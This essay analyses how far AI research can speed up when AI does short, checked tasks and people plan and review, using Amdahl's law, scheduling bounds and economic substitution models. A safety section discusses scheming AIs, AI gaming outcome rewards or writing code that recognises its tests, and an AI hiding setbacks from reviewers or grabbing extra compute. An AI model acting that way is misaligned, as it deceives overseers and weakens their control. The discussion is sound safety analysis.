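# Serial experiments and human planning as limits on the speed of AI research done in short tasks

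## What it means to automate AI research in short tasks

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It consists of devising training methods, collecting data, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The companies that build AI already use their own models for much of this work, and they can automate it in two broad ways. They can train a system to carry out a whole project, from first idea to finished result, or they can divide the project into short tasks, which is called decomposed automation. Each task has its own instructions and check, an AI finishes it in minutes or hours, and people decide how the tasks fit together.

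That last job, orchestration, means choosing the tasks, ordering and assigning them, judging the results and combining them. The orchestrator could be an AI system, but under decomposed automation it is a person.

### One project, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training recipe beats the old one. A recipe is the set of choices that govern how a model learns, such as the mix of data and how much each batch of examples changes the model. The durations below are invented, but the order of the steps is typical.

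| Step | Who or what does it | Days without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the idea and decide that it deserves computing time | Person | 0.5 |
| Search for earlier attempts | AI, as a short task | 0.5 |
| Settle what counts as a fair comparison and a real win | Person, from an AI's draft | 0.5 |
| Write and test the code | AI, as several short tasks | 2 |
| Train small models with both recipes | Computation | 1 |
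| Find out what went wrong and choose settings for the large runs | Person, with an AI's plots | 1 |
| Train larger models with both recipes | Computation | 3 |
| Analyse the results and write them up | AI, as short tasks | 1 |
| Accept the result, reject it or ask for another round | Person | 0.5 |

The short tasks take three and a half of the ten days. They suit an AI because a reviewer can check each one without waiting for the rest of the project. For instance, the reviewer can check that the new code reproduces the old recipe's known score before using it on the new recipe.

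Computation takes four more days, and a faster programmer, human or AI, would not shorten them. The laboratory can use extra chips to run several copies of each training run at the same time, differing only in their random starting values, to see whether the gap between the recipes is more than noise. This adds no days. But the laboratory cannot start the large runs until it has read the results of the small ones, because those results determine the settings. The project therefore has a serial depth of two, meaning that it needs two successive rounds of experiments, however many runs each round contains. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. In a project this small, it includes every row of the table.

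People do the work of the remaining two and a half days, partly by choice. Current models readily propose the next experiment, but decomposed automation leaves the decision to a person, more for safety than because the models lack skill. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers and policy experts, divides the work similarly. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprises and decide which ideas get computing time. The report's ranking of research tasks puts orchestration at the top, above engineering, running experiments and coming up with ideas.

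If every short task in the table took no time, the project would still take six and a half days, or 65 percent of its original duration. This share, which automation does not shorten, is the project's serial fraction. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the maximum speedup for a given serial fraction.

### Why anyone would want it this way

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler set out an early and detailed version of the idea. He argued that research already consists of component tasks that people can inspect and automate one at a time, so runaway improvement would not need the single self-rewriting agent that many writers on advanced AI had assumed. He expected AI to speed up human tasks of every kind, including any AI research tasks that still need a human, and therefore to speed up all of AI research. The system of tools as a whole would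 help improve itself, though no single tool would need to do so. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, a large collection of bounded services that includes the service of developing new ones. People would move from building things to describing tasks and evaluating performance.

Part of the safety argument in that proposal is out of date. Drexler expected optimisation to remove every ability a task did not need, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Today one general model translates, plans and writes training code, and a laboratory uses the same model for nearly every row of the table. Laboratories can no longer count on a model's abilities being narrow, but they can still give it a narrow job and a narrow reward.

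Drexler also argued that human oversight need not slow research down, distinguishing three kinds of involvement. Participation means acting inside the research loop, where a person can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for danger; both can happen outside the loop. The argument holds for the laboratory Drexler had in mind, where automated management components allocate resources and people guide the work from outside the loop, but it fails for the recipe project. There, the person who reads the small runs and picks settings for the large ones is participating, and the large runs cannot start until that person decides. The argument therefore applies to a laboratory that has already automated much of its orchestration.

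A laboratory that trains an AI to do short tasks has to decide what to reward. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation then working on automated literature review, sorts machine-learning systems by what their trainers supervise. In an outcome-based system, trainers optimise the system end to end and supervise the final result. In a process-based system, people break the job into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each step. Ought compares process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the modules, rather than because they had watched a hundred similar telescopes unfold.

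In the recipe project, an outcome reward might be the new recipe's margin over the old one on a benchmark. That margin could come from a real improvement, but also from a carelessly tuned old recipe or test questions that had leaked into the training data. Supervising the process means asking, before anyone knows which recipe won, whether both got the same tuning effort and whether there are enough repeat runs to trust the gap. Ought argued for process supervision because some important work, such as forecasts over decades, produces no outcome in time to train on, and because a capable system will eventually find ways to game whatever outcome measure its trainers choose.

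Short tasks can still use outcome supervision rather than process supervision, as when an automated test grades an hour of coding. Ought placed Drexler's services in this middle ground between process and outcome supervision, because each service has a clear role in the larger system but learns from its own outcomes. An AI can still cheat on a one-hour task, for example by writing code that recognises the test, but the reviewer then has only an hour's work to inspect.

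### What "short" limits

The safety case for short tasks rests on the fact that training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. If the score for an hour's work is final when the hour ends, effort the system puts towards next month's results cannot raise that score and may well lower it. When training covers a whole project, an early action can earn reward because it helps weeks later. Such actions might include securing extra computing time or hiding a setback from a reviewer. A system rewarded only for short, checked work therefore has less occasion to acquire long-range goals of its own.

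The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses the danger of scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the period that training scores, and Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes such goals more likely.

"Short" describes the length of an episode, the stretch of work over which the trainers compute a reward. The model can stay in use for any length of time. A laboratory can call the same model a thousand times in a six-month project, and the training is still short-horizon as long as the reward for each call depended only on that call. If the laboratory instead scores the finished project and uses that score to reinforce all thousand calls, the training is long-horizon, even if no call lasted more than an hour.

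Carlsmith gives a toy example of what repeated calls can achieve. Someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes a step, is rewarded for that step alone, then proposes another. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the sequence may reach a goal that neither the person's own planning nor any single call could. A person who can't tell good steps from merely plausible ones will get plans that look good but fail. Carlsmith notes that this is still a milder failure than plans aimed at an AI takeover.

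None of this guarantees safety. Laboratories already use brief exchanges to train chat models to refuse help with a bomb that might not go off for ten years, so even training in short episodes can aim to make a model care about the distant future. Developers may also have less control over a model's goals than the argument requires, and it may be fairly easy to convert a strong short-horizon system into a long-horizon one. Carlsmith grants all of these worries but still judges the short-horizon approach "quite a bit safer" than directly building an AI with a long-term goal. That judgment seems right, because the approach removes one source of pressure toward long-term goals and relies on people who can check the steps. Their checking takes time, which slows the research.

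### Three kinds of speedup

Estimates of how much AI accelerates AI research in 2026 run from well under two to eight, largely because they measure different things.

Task speed is how much faster one piece of work goes. A machine-learning researcher at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe said that, on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken hours. The speedup may not be as large on other tasks.

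Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work, as a whole, with AI than without it. It is nearly always smaller than the largest speedups on individual tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives a simple example in a note on how people switch tasks. An engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of code changes but doesn't speed up documents. The same output now takes six hours, an uplift of 33 percent. If the engineer still spends four hours on each, they finish four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50 percent. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the true gain in value lies between those two figures, even though code changes went twice as fast.

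The gap widens when AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing them only because they are quick. METR calls these Cadillac tasks. For example, an elaborate interactive dashboard for the recipe project might take a fiftieth of the time it once did but not help answer the project's question.

Researchers report the same gap between speed and value. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a 3x change in speed, while the median change in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figures may be too high, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and participants in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

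Progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve once every bottleneck is taken into account. Researchers are only one input to progress. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be nothing worth running on it.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimates all three levels for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, though not all of his colleagues agree with his calculation. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding once filled half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a labour uplift of the square root of eight, about 2.8x. After accounting for the share of progress that depends on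 computing power, Kwa gets a progress speedup of about 1.8x. All of these figures would be lower if AI writes wordier code. Kwa estimates that if it writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function, labour uplift falls to around 2x.

Safety commitments also refer to progress speedup. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the latest evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*,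 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4x when METR included other laboratories' models.

We can learn little about decomposed automation from a claim that AI makes research three or eight times faster until we know which speed has changed. How much progress does a laboratory give up by keeping people in charge of planning, compared with one that trains a system to run whole projects? Is the loss large enough to make laboratories abandon the arrangement? Drexler held that competition gives little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems. Ought was less confident. It expected strong pressure to tune the parts of a system for its overall results, since end-to-end training can almost always improve any single measure, and noted that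 computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and later abandoned them.

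## Amdahl's law and how to calculate a research speedup

Amdahl's law began as an argument about hardware. In the 1960s many computer designers expected large gains from connecting many processors to work on one problem. Gene Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, pointed out that about 40 percent of the instructions in real programs did housekeeping, such as managing data, and that a computer apparently had to carry these out one after another. A specialised machine might halve the housekeeping, but Amdahl thought it very unlikely that any machine could cut it to a third. Even if everything else took no time, programs would run only five to seven times faster. The paper contains no equations, and other people later turned its argument into a formula.

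To derive it, let a project take one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time that goes to work AI can speed up. If AI does that work S times faster, it takes p/S instead of p. The rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/S)

As S grows, p/S shrinks toward zero, so the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p) but cannot exceed it. The recipe project has a serial fraction of 65 percent, so it could go at most 1.54 times faster.

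### A project of 100 hours

Another invented project has 100 hours on its critical path: 40 of coding, 30 of waiting for training runs, 20 of planning and 10 of review. AI speeds up only the coding.

| Speed of coding | Hours for the whole project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 1x |
| 2x | 80 | 1.25x |
| 5x | 68 | 1.47x |
| 20x | 62 | 1.61x |
| Instant | 60 | 1.67x |

The first doubling of coding speed saves 20 hours, while going from 20x to instant coding saves only two. At 20x, planning and review take 30 of the remaining 62 hours, or nearly half, up from less than a third originally. Halving the planning time at that point would save ten hours and raise the overall speedup to 1.92x, more than even instant coding could achieve alone.

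To extend the formula to any number of activities, we divide each activity's share of the original time by its own speedup, add the results, and take one over the total. If coding goes 20 times faster, people plan and review twice as fast with an AI's help, and training runs take as long as before, the project needs 47 hours, a speedup of 2.13x. An activity can also get slower. If coding goes 20 times faster but leaves reviewers with twice as much to read, and everything else takes as long as it originally did, the project needs 72 hours, a speedup of 1.39x.

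The same arithmetic gives the speed lost by keeping people in charge of planning and review. If coding is instant but people still plan and review, the speedup is at most 1.67x. If an AI system also planned and reviewed instantly, only the 30 hours of waiting would remain, and the limit would be 3.33x. Keeping people in charge therefore slows this project by at most a factor of two, and by that much only if the AI's plans are as good as the people's. The factor would be different for a project with a different mix of hours.

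*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, uses the same formula with AI agents in place of processors. The serial fraction is the share of subtasks new enough to need human thought, and adding agents does not speed up those subtasks.

### When tasks can overlap

So far every hour has been on the critical path. Most projects have some tasks that can run side by side, and for these computer scientists use a dependency graph, in which each task is a point and an arrow leads from it to every task that must wait for it. In lecture notes on parallel programming, Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, defines two quantities on such a graph. The work, W, is the total time of all the tasks. The span, C, is the length of the critical path. One worker needs W to finish everything, and no number of workers can finish sooner than C, so

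speedup from adding workers ≤ W/C

In the 100-hour project, W and C are equal, so extra agents would save no time. Any speedup has to come from making individual steps faster.

In a project with some room for overlap, a person might spend a day planning a comparison of six training tricks. AI agents then spend a day on each trick, coding it and running a small test. The person spends a day reading the six results and picking a winner, agents run four follow-up checks on it at a day each, and the person spends a final day deciding whether to accept the result. The work totals 13 days, but the critical path is five days because it includes one task from each of the five stages. However many agents the laboratory assigns, the project can go at most 13/5, or 2.6, times faster.

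How close can a limited number of agents get? The mathematician Richard Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), proved a result that gives an upper limit on the time. If unlimited workers could finish in C steps, then P workers can finish within

C + (W − C)/P

We can prove this by grouping the tasks by the step in which the unlimited team would do them. If a step contains n tasks, P workers need n/P rounds, rounded up, to finish it, which is at most (n + P − 1)/P. Adding this bound over all C steps gives a total of at most (W + C(P − 1))/P rounds, which equals the expression above.

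| Agents | Brent's limit, in days | Best schedule, in days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 1x |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 1.63x |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 2.17x |
| 6 | 6.3 | 5 | 2.6x |
| 100 | 5.1 | 5 | 2.6x |

A seventh agent would have nothing to do, but faster agents would still help. If six agents each took a twentieth of a day per task, the project would take 3.1 days, a speedup of 4.2x. Even with instant agents, the project would take the three days on which a person plans, chooses and decides, so the speedup could not exceed 13/3, or 4.33x. This is again Amdahl's limit, since only ten of the 13 days can be sped up.

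A laboratory can get near these figures with simple scheduling. Lecturers at MIT (2024) prove a slightly looser limit, W/P + C, for a team whose only rule is that nobody sits idle while a task is ready. Each day, either all P workers are busy, which can happen on at most W/P days, or every ready task is already under way, which shortens the remaining critical path by a day and so can happen on at most C days. Westrick notes that such a team takes at most twice as long as it would under the best possible schedule. The difficult part of orchestration is therefore deciding which tasks to create and interpreting their results, rather than choosing the order in which agents do them.

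Brent's calculation leaves out the time workers spend passing results to one another, so agents that have to coordinate will be slower than calculated. It also assumes that the graph is known in advance. In the example, nobody can write the four follow-up checks until the person has picked a winner, and many experiments depend on earlier ones in this way.

### A workload that grows

Amdahl's formula assumes that the amount of work stays the same. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that hardly anyone uses a bigger computer to do the same work. At Sandia National Laboratories, scientists with a 1,024-processor machine made their simulations more detailed and let them run for about as long as before. The parallel part of the program grew with the machine, while serial steps such as loading the program took about the same amount of time.

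This changes the result a great deal. With a serial share of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics and engineering problems. The comparison was with the time that a single processor would have needed for the same enlarged problem. If s and p are the serial and parallel shares of time on the large machine, and N is the number of processors, Gustafson's formula is

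scaled speedup = s + pN

If the team in the 100-hour project keeps the same schedule but codes 20 times as fast, its 40 hours of coding produce what would once have taken 800 hours. The scaled speedup is 0.6 + 0.4 × 20, or 8.6x. The 1.61x in the earlier table is lower because it is the speedup for the original, smaller project. Shi's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (1996) argued that the two laws agree when they refer to the same work. Without AI, the enlarged project would have taken 860 hours, 93 percent of them spent coding, and Amdahl's formula also gives 8.6x for that share.

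The right figure for a laboratory depends on how useful the other 760 hours' worth of code is. If the project's question needed only the original 40 hours' worth, the extra code does not bring the answer any sooner, and it may consist largely of what METR calls Cadillac tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* similarly argues that, under Gustafson's law, agents get through more routine problems in the same time but do not speed up exploration.

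Gustafson's result is also hard to apply to research because it depends on the serial part staying the same size as the work grows. Loading a program takes about as long for a fine simulation as for a coarse one, but a person who reviews 20 times as much code at the same rate needs 200 hours instead of ten.

### Replacing one kind of work with another

A team can also reach the same result through different steps. When coding takes little time, a researcher might rule out a hypothesis with a quick simulation instead of a training run. Good judgement can replace experiments too. If a more experienced planner saw that a third of the runs in the 100-hour project were pointless, skipping them would save ten hours of waiting without making any step faster.

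Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research computing power, K, and cognitive labour, L, as

research effort = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When the relative price of the two inputs changes by 1 percent, a company that minimises its costs changes the ratio of the inputs it uses by σ percent. Because σ is the same for every mix of inputs, economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function.

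If σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and whichever is scarcer determines the output. If σ is one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ). Each doubling of labour then raises output by the same percentage, which is less than 100%, however many times labour has already doubled. If σ is above one, the inputs replace each other so easily that a shortage of either is not a major obstacle.

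To turn this into a speedup, one has to ask how a team would reorganise itself once AI had made part of its work cheap. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, solves this for a research group that spreads a fixed budget over its tasks as productively as it can. In the symbols of Amdahl's law, with p as the accelerated tasks' share of the budget at the start, the result is

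speedup = ((1 − p) + p × S^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to zero gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches one, the expression approaches S^p, the Cobb-Douglas case. For a share of 40 percent, as for coding in the 100-hour project, the overall speedup depends heavily on σ.

| Elasticity σ | Speedup when 40 percent of the work goes 20 times faster | Limit when that work is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 1.61x | 1.67x |
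| 0.5 | 2.10x | 2.78x |
| 0.61 | 2.29x | 3.71x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.31x | None |

The value 0.61 comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models AI gradually taking over research tasks. The gap between the rows widens quickly as more tasks are automated. When nine-tenths of the tasks are automated and instant, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 10x, while an elasticity of 0.61 raises the limit to about 370x. However, Tadepalli's model covers only AI thinking replacing human thinking, and leaves out limits on the computing power available for experiments.

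Kwa estimates labour uplift at Anthropic as the square root of eight, or about 2.8x, using a Cobb-Douglas calculation with a share of one half. If he had allowed no substitution, the same eightfold increase in coding speed would have given 1.78x. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) also assume Cobb-Douglas in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They note that if scientists are harder to replace than this assumption implies, the best investment plan may include more spending on scientists.

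Nobody has a good measurement of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured computing power directly, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour and chips can easily replace each other. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean no substitution. The estimates differ because chips had become cheaper relative to researchers, while large experiments had become more expensive as the models grew. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. The two estimates are too far apart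 to rule out any value of σ in the table.

For the 100-hour project, I would trust the top of the table more than the bottom.

Jones's research group can move money freely between tasks, but it cannot move hours on a critical path so easily. Spare coding time does not make a training run finish sooner, and sharing a decision between two people does not halve the time it takes.

### Task share, AI productivity and bottlenecks

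Jones built the model to find the conditions under which AI would dramatically speed up a field of research. The speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The parameter θ sets the strength of these bottlenecks by determining how the outputs of individual tasks are averaged into progress. At θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, so a very good result on one task can make up for poor results on others. At θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, at θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as θ approaches minus infinity, progress depends only on the weakest task. The elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 corresponds to the row for 0.5 in the table above.

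Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI keeps increasing the output of one of them. The geometric mean of the two outputs grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

Jones thinks most research is closer to the harmonic mean. In earlier work on hundreds of scientific and technological fields, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ from how teams' output varied with their members, and found it was about −1 for the median field. That evidence is about teams of people, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Jones also points out that a computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take a person a lifetime, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

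With θ at −1 and machines of all kinds taking a third of the research budget, Jones calculates that infinitely productive machines would multiply the rate of progress by only 2.25 if they did no more tasks than they do now. If AI does only half of those machine tasks, and microscopes, buildings and the like do the rest, infinitely productive AI would multiply the rate by 1.44. If infinitely productive AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, the multiplier of 2.25 would rise to 4, and if it took over 90 percent of them, to 225. Once AI is good at its tasks, a laboratory therefore gains far more by giving it new kinds of tasks than by improving it at the ones it already does. Decomposed automation deliberately leaves some tasks to people, so the laboratory gives up part of that larger gain.

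Jones describes Amdahl's law as the harmonic mean, θ = −1, whereas the table above lists it under σ = 0. Both are correct. Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean of speeds when the division of work is fixed, and speeding up a third of the work then gives an overall speedup of at most 1.5x. Jones's 2.25x is higher because the group spends the money it saves on the tasks that are still slow.

### The dispute over AI 2027

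These questions came up in an argument over *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. By their median estimates, people would need well over a century to develop superintelligence without help from AI or additional computing power. They then divided the time for each stage of that work by the speedup they expected from AI, which reduced the total to a few years. They expected a 5x speedup from a system that outdoes the best engineers at coding, 25x from one that outdoes the best researchers, and 250x from one that is vastly better still.

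Steve Newman, a software engineer, objected in the post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that speedups of this size require AI to accelerate practically every part of the work, including cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and evaluating safety. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. In the comments, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the workload. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but hardly helps with the other ten, those ten still take at least 1 percent of the original time, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

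Kokotajlo and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection. They imagined an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Progress could still more than double if the AI chose much better experiments. Their argument is sound because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of experiments, and choosing better ones shortens the list. Newman replied that AI development involves too many different activities for gains in one to make up for all the others, and that AI would probably develop good experimental judgement later than coding skill.

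The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a stronger reply. *AI 2027* defines its superhuman AI researcher as a system that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies. By that definition, the laboratory never has to wait for a person. Even if the AI were only as good as people at Newman's ten awkward activities, it would do them 30 times faster, and the limit would rise from 100x to 3,000x. Any remaining bottleneck would have to lie outside the researchers' thinking, and Greenblatt thought the obvious candidate was computing power for experiments.

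Another reader countered that one activity might take people 100 years while 199 others take a year each, and that AI might be 100 times better at the slow one. Newman replied that AI research does not depend so heavily on a single serial activity, and challenged the reader to name one. The challenge is fair, but Newman's own objection also depends on some activities staying slow. Newman suggested candidates, such as choosing which experiments to run and judging the quality of AI output on subjective tasks, but did not estimate how much of the work they make up or how long they would remain hard to automate.

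In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He instead questioned how long it would take to build systems that meet such broad definitions, and whether those systems could deliver the speedups with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, data and human experts. He also asked for a full list of the activities that go into a new model, which he had been unable to find. Greenblatt thought the forecast's speedups were too high.

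Newman shows that a 25x speedup allows at most four of every 100 hours of work to stay at their original speed, and a 250x speedup allows at most 24 minutes. But a long list of activities does not show that any of them will stay slow. Dividing the work into more activities makes it more likely that at least one will, but each then takes a smaller share of the time, and the limit depends on the combined share of those that stay slow. Greenblatt shows in reply that a system able to do everything researchers do would escape the limit on human labour, but not that such a system is near or that experiments will finish any faster.

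A laboratory that automates research in short tasks can't fully avoid the limit in either of these ways. Its slow activities are known in advance, because people do the planning and review by design. Those people also choose the experiments. An AI adviser can help them choose better and so run fewer experiments, but a person still has to make each choice. Planning, review and waiting for runs make up 60 percent of the 100-hour project, so at the modest speedups considered here, the limit doesn't depend on a leftover 1 percent of the work.

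## Experiments that must wait for earlier results

A laboratory that keeps people in charge of planning can still try to spend less time waiting for runs, the other slow part of the work. Buying more chips lets it run more experiments at once, which helps a great deal when the experiments are independent but much less when each one depends on the last.

### Why experiments form chains

Even a single training run is a chain of steps. The computer processes a batch of examples, uses them to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and then computes the next adjustment from the updated weights. More chips can process larger batches, which up to a point reduces the number of steps, but each step must still wait for the one before it. The economist Phil Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*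 (2026) that extra computing power lets a laboratory run more of these chains side by side. Shortening a chain takes better technology, such as faster chips.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to explain why extra processors sometimes don't help. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle the squares depend on each other, so most of the people would have to wait. The paper calls a problem inherently serial if no manageable number of processors can solve it in a number of steps that grows much more slowly than the problem's size. This describes the worst case, though, and an approximate answer may need far fewer successive steps. Laboratories often want only an approximate answer, such as which of two training recipes is better, and can sometimes get it without a full-length run.

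Researchers also have to read one result before they know what to try next. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research organisation Epoch AI. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result that often contains smaller loops. For example, someone coding a test of a new model design might run into a bug or an odd number, guess at the cause, and have to run another experiment to check the guess before continuing the original test. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method.

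Some improvements are of no use until others are in place. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible, one change limited how far back in the text the model looks. Another widened that limit gradually during training, which nobody could have tuned before the limit existed. Small savings also become easier to detect after large ones. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the original program took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight chips in early 2024. Competitors had cut that to three minutes by January 2025, and later reached 2 minutes 20 seconds. A saving of five seconds is 0.2 percent of 45 minutes, which random variation between runs could easily hide, but nearly 3 percent of three minutes.

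### Two kinds of search

Suppose a laboratory has 1,023 new recipes to test, none of which depends on another, and each test takes a day. Testing them one at a time would take almost three years, but with enough chips the laboratory could test them all in one day.

Now suppose it wants to find the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. (The learning rate controls how much each batch changes the model.) There are 1,024 candidate rates in order, the lowest is known to work, and whenever one rate is stable, so are all the lower ones. A test in the middle of the range rules out half of the candidates, so one test a day finds the answer in ten days. If the laboratory runs k evenly spaced tests a day, they split the remaining candidates into k + 1 groups, and the results show which group contains the answer. The search takes r days, where r is the smallest whole number for which

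(k + 1)^r ≥ 1,024

| Tests per day | Days to test 1,023 independent recipes | Days to find the threshold | Total tests to find the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 341 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 33 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1 | 1,023 |

With 31 tests a day, the laboratory gets through the recipes 31 times faster but finds the threshold only five times faster. Cutting one more day from the threshold search takes more than 16 times as many tests.

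Strictly speaking, the threshold search has a serial depth of one, because a large enough laboratory could finish it in a single round by running every test that earlier results might have called for. Most of those tests would be wasted, and the waste grows quickly when choices interact. If a project has three settings with 1,024 values each, and the best value of each depends on the other two, testing every combination in one round takes more than a billion runs. Trammell imagines the extreme case, a laboratory that skips training and tries every possible model. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a building that stored all the possible models.

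### Parallel and sequential projects

Economists studied this choice long before it came up in AI research. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) built a mathematical model to help the US Air Force decide how many competing projects to run in the early, cheap stages of a programme. He did the work for RAND, a research institute studying how the Air Force developed its equipment. Nelson found that the case for parallel projects was clearest when the desired advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

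Running approaches in parallel saves time but costs more, because some of the work is unnecessary. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) analysed projects with many possible approaches, each unlikely to succeed. Suppose each approach takes a month and has a one in ten chance of working. A team that tries them one at a time needs ten months and ten approaches on average. If it tries ten at a time, at least one succeeds in 65 percent of rounds, so the team needs about 1.5 rounds, or 15 approaches, on average. It finishes about 6.5 times sooner for roughly 1.5 times the cost.

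A later paper, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2007), found that it is worth supporting more approaches when the potential benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to work. Mixing parallel and sequential trials gave higher profits, but allowing more than two successive periods added little. The threshold search also gains little from more than two rounds. Two rounds of 31 tests avoid 961 of the 1,023 tests that a single round would need, and using ten rounds avoids only another 52.

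This is encouraging for AI laboratories, which can run many small experiments at once and reserve their large runs for the approaches that do best. But Scherer's 1966 analysis assumes that the team can identify its possible approaches, and in research a surprising result often suggests one that nobody had listed. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper about crash programmes to build human-level AI, argues that it is hard to use money to speed up work on problems that researchers must solve in sequence. Slow feedback on any one of these problems slows the whole programme.

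### A ceiling on parallel work

In economic models of research, the rate of progress is usually proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers. The parallelization exponent, λ, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate if λ is 1 and raises it by 32 percent if λ is 0.4. As with the Cobb-Douglas function, the rate has no upper limit, so a laboratory could reach any speed by adding enough researchers.

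Trammell thinks this is implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas in parallel, but somebody would have to build it first. Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on the field's "parallelization technology", meaning its tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold while the ceiling doubles, a field that was already at its ceiling gets only twice as much useful effort.

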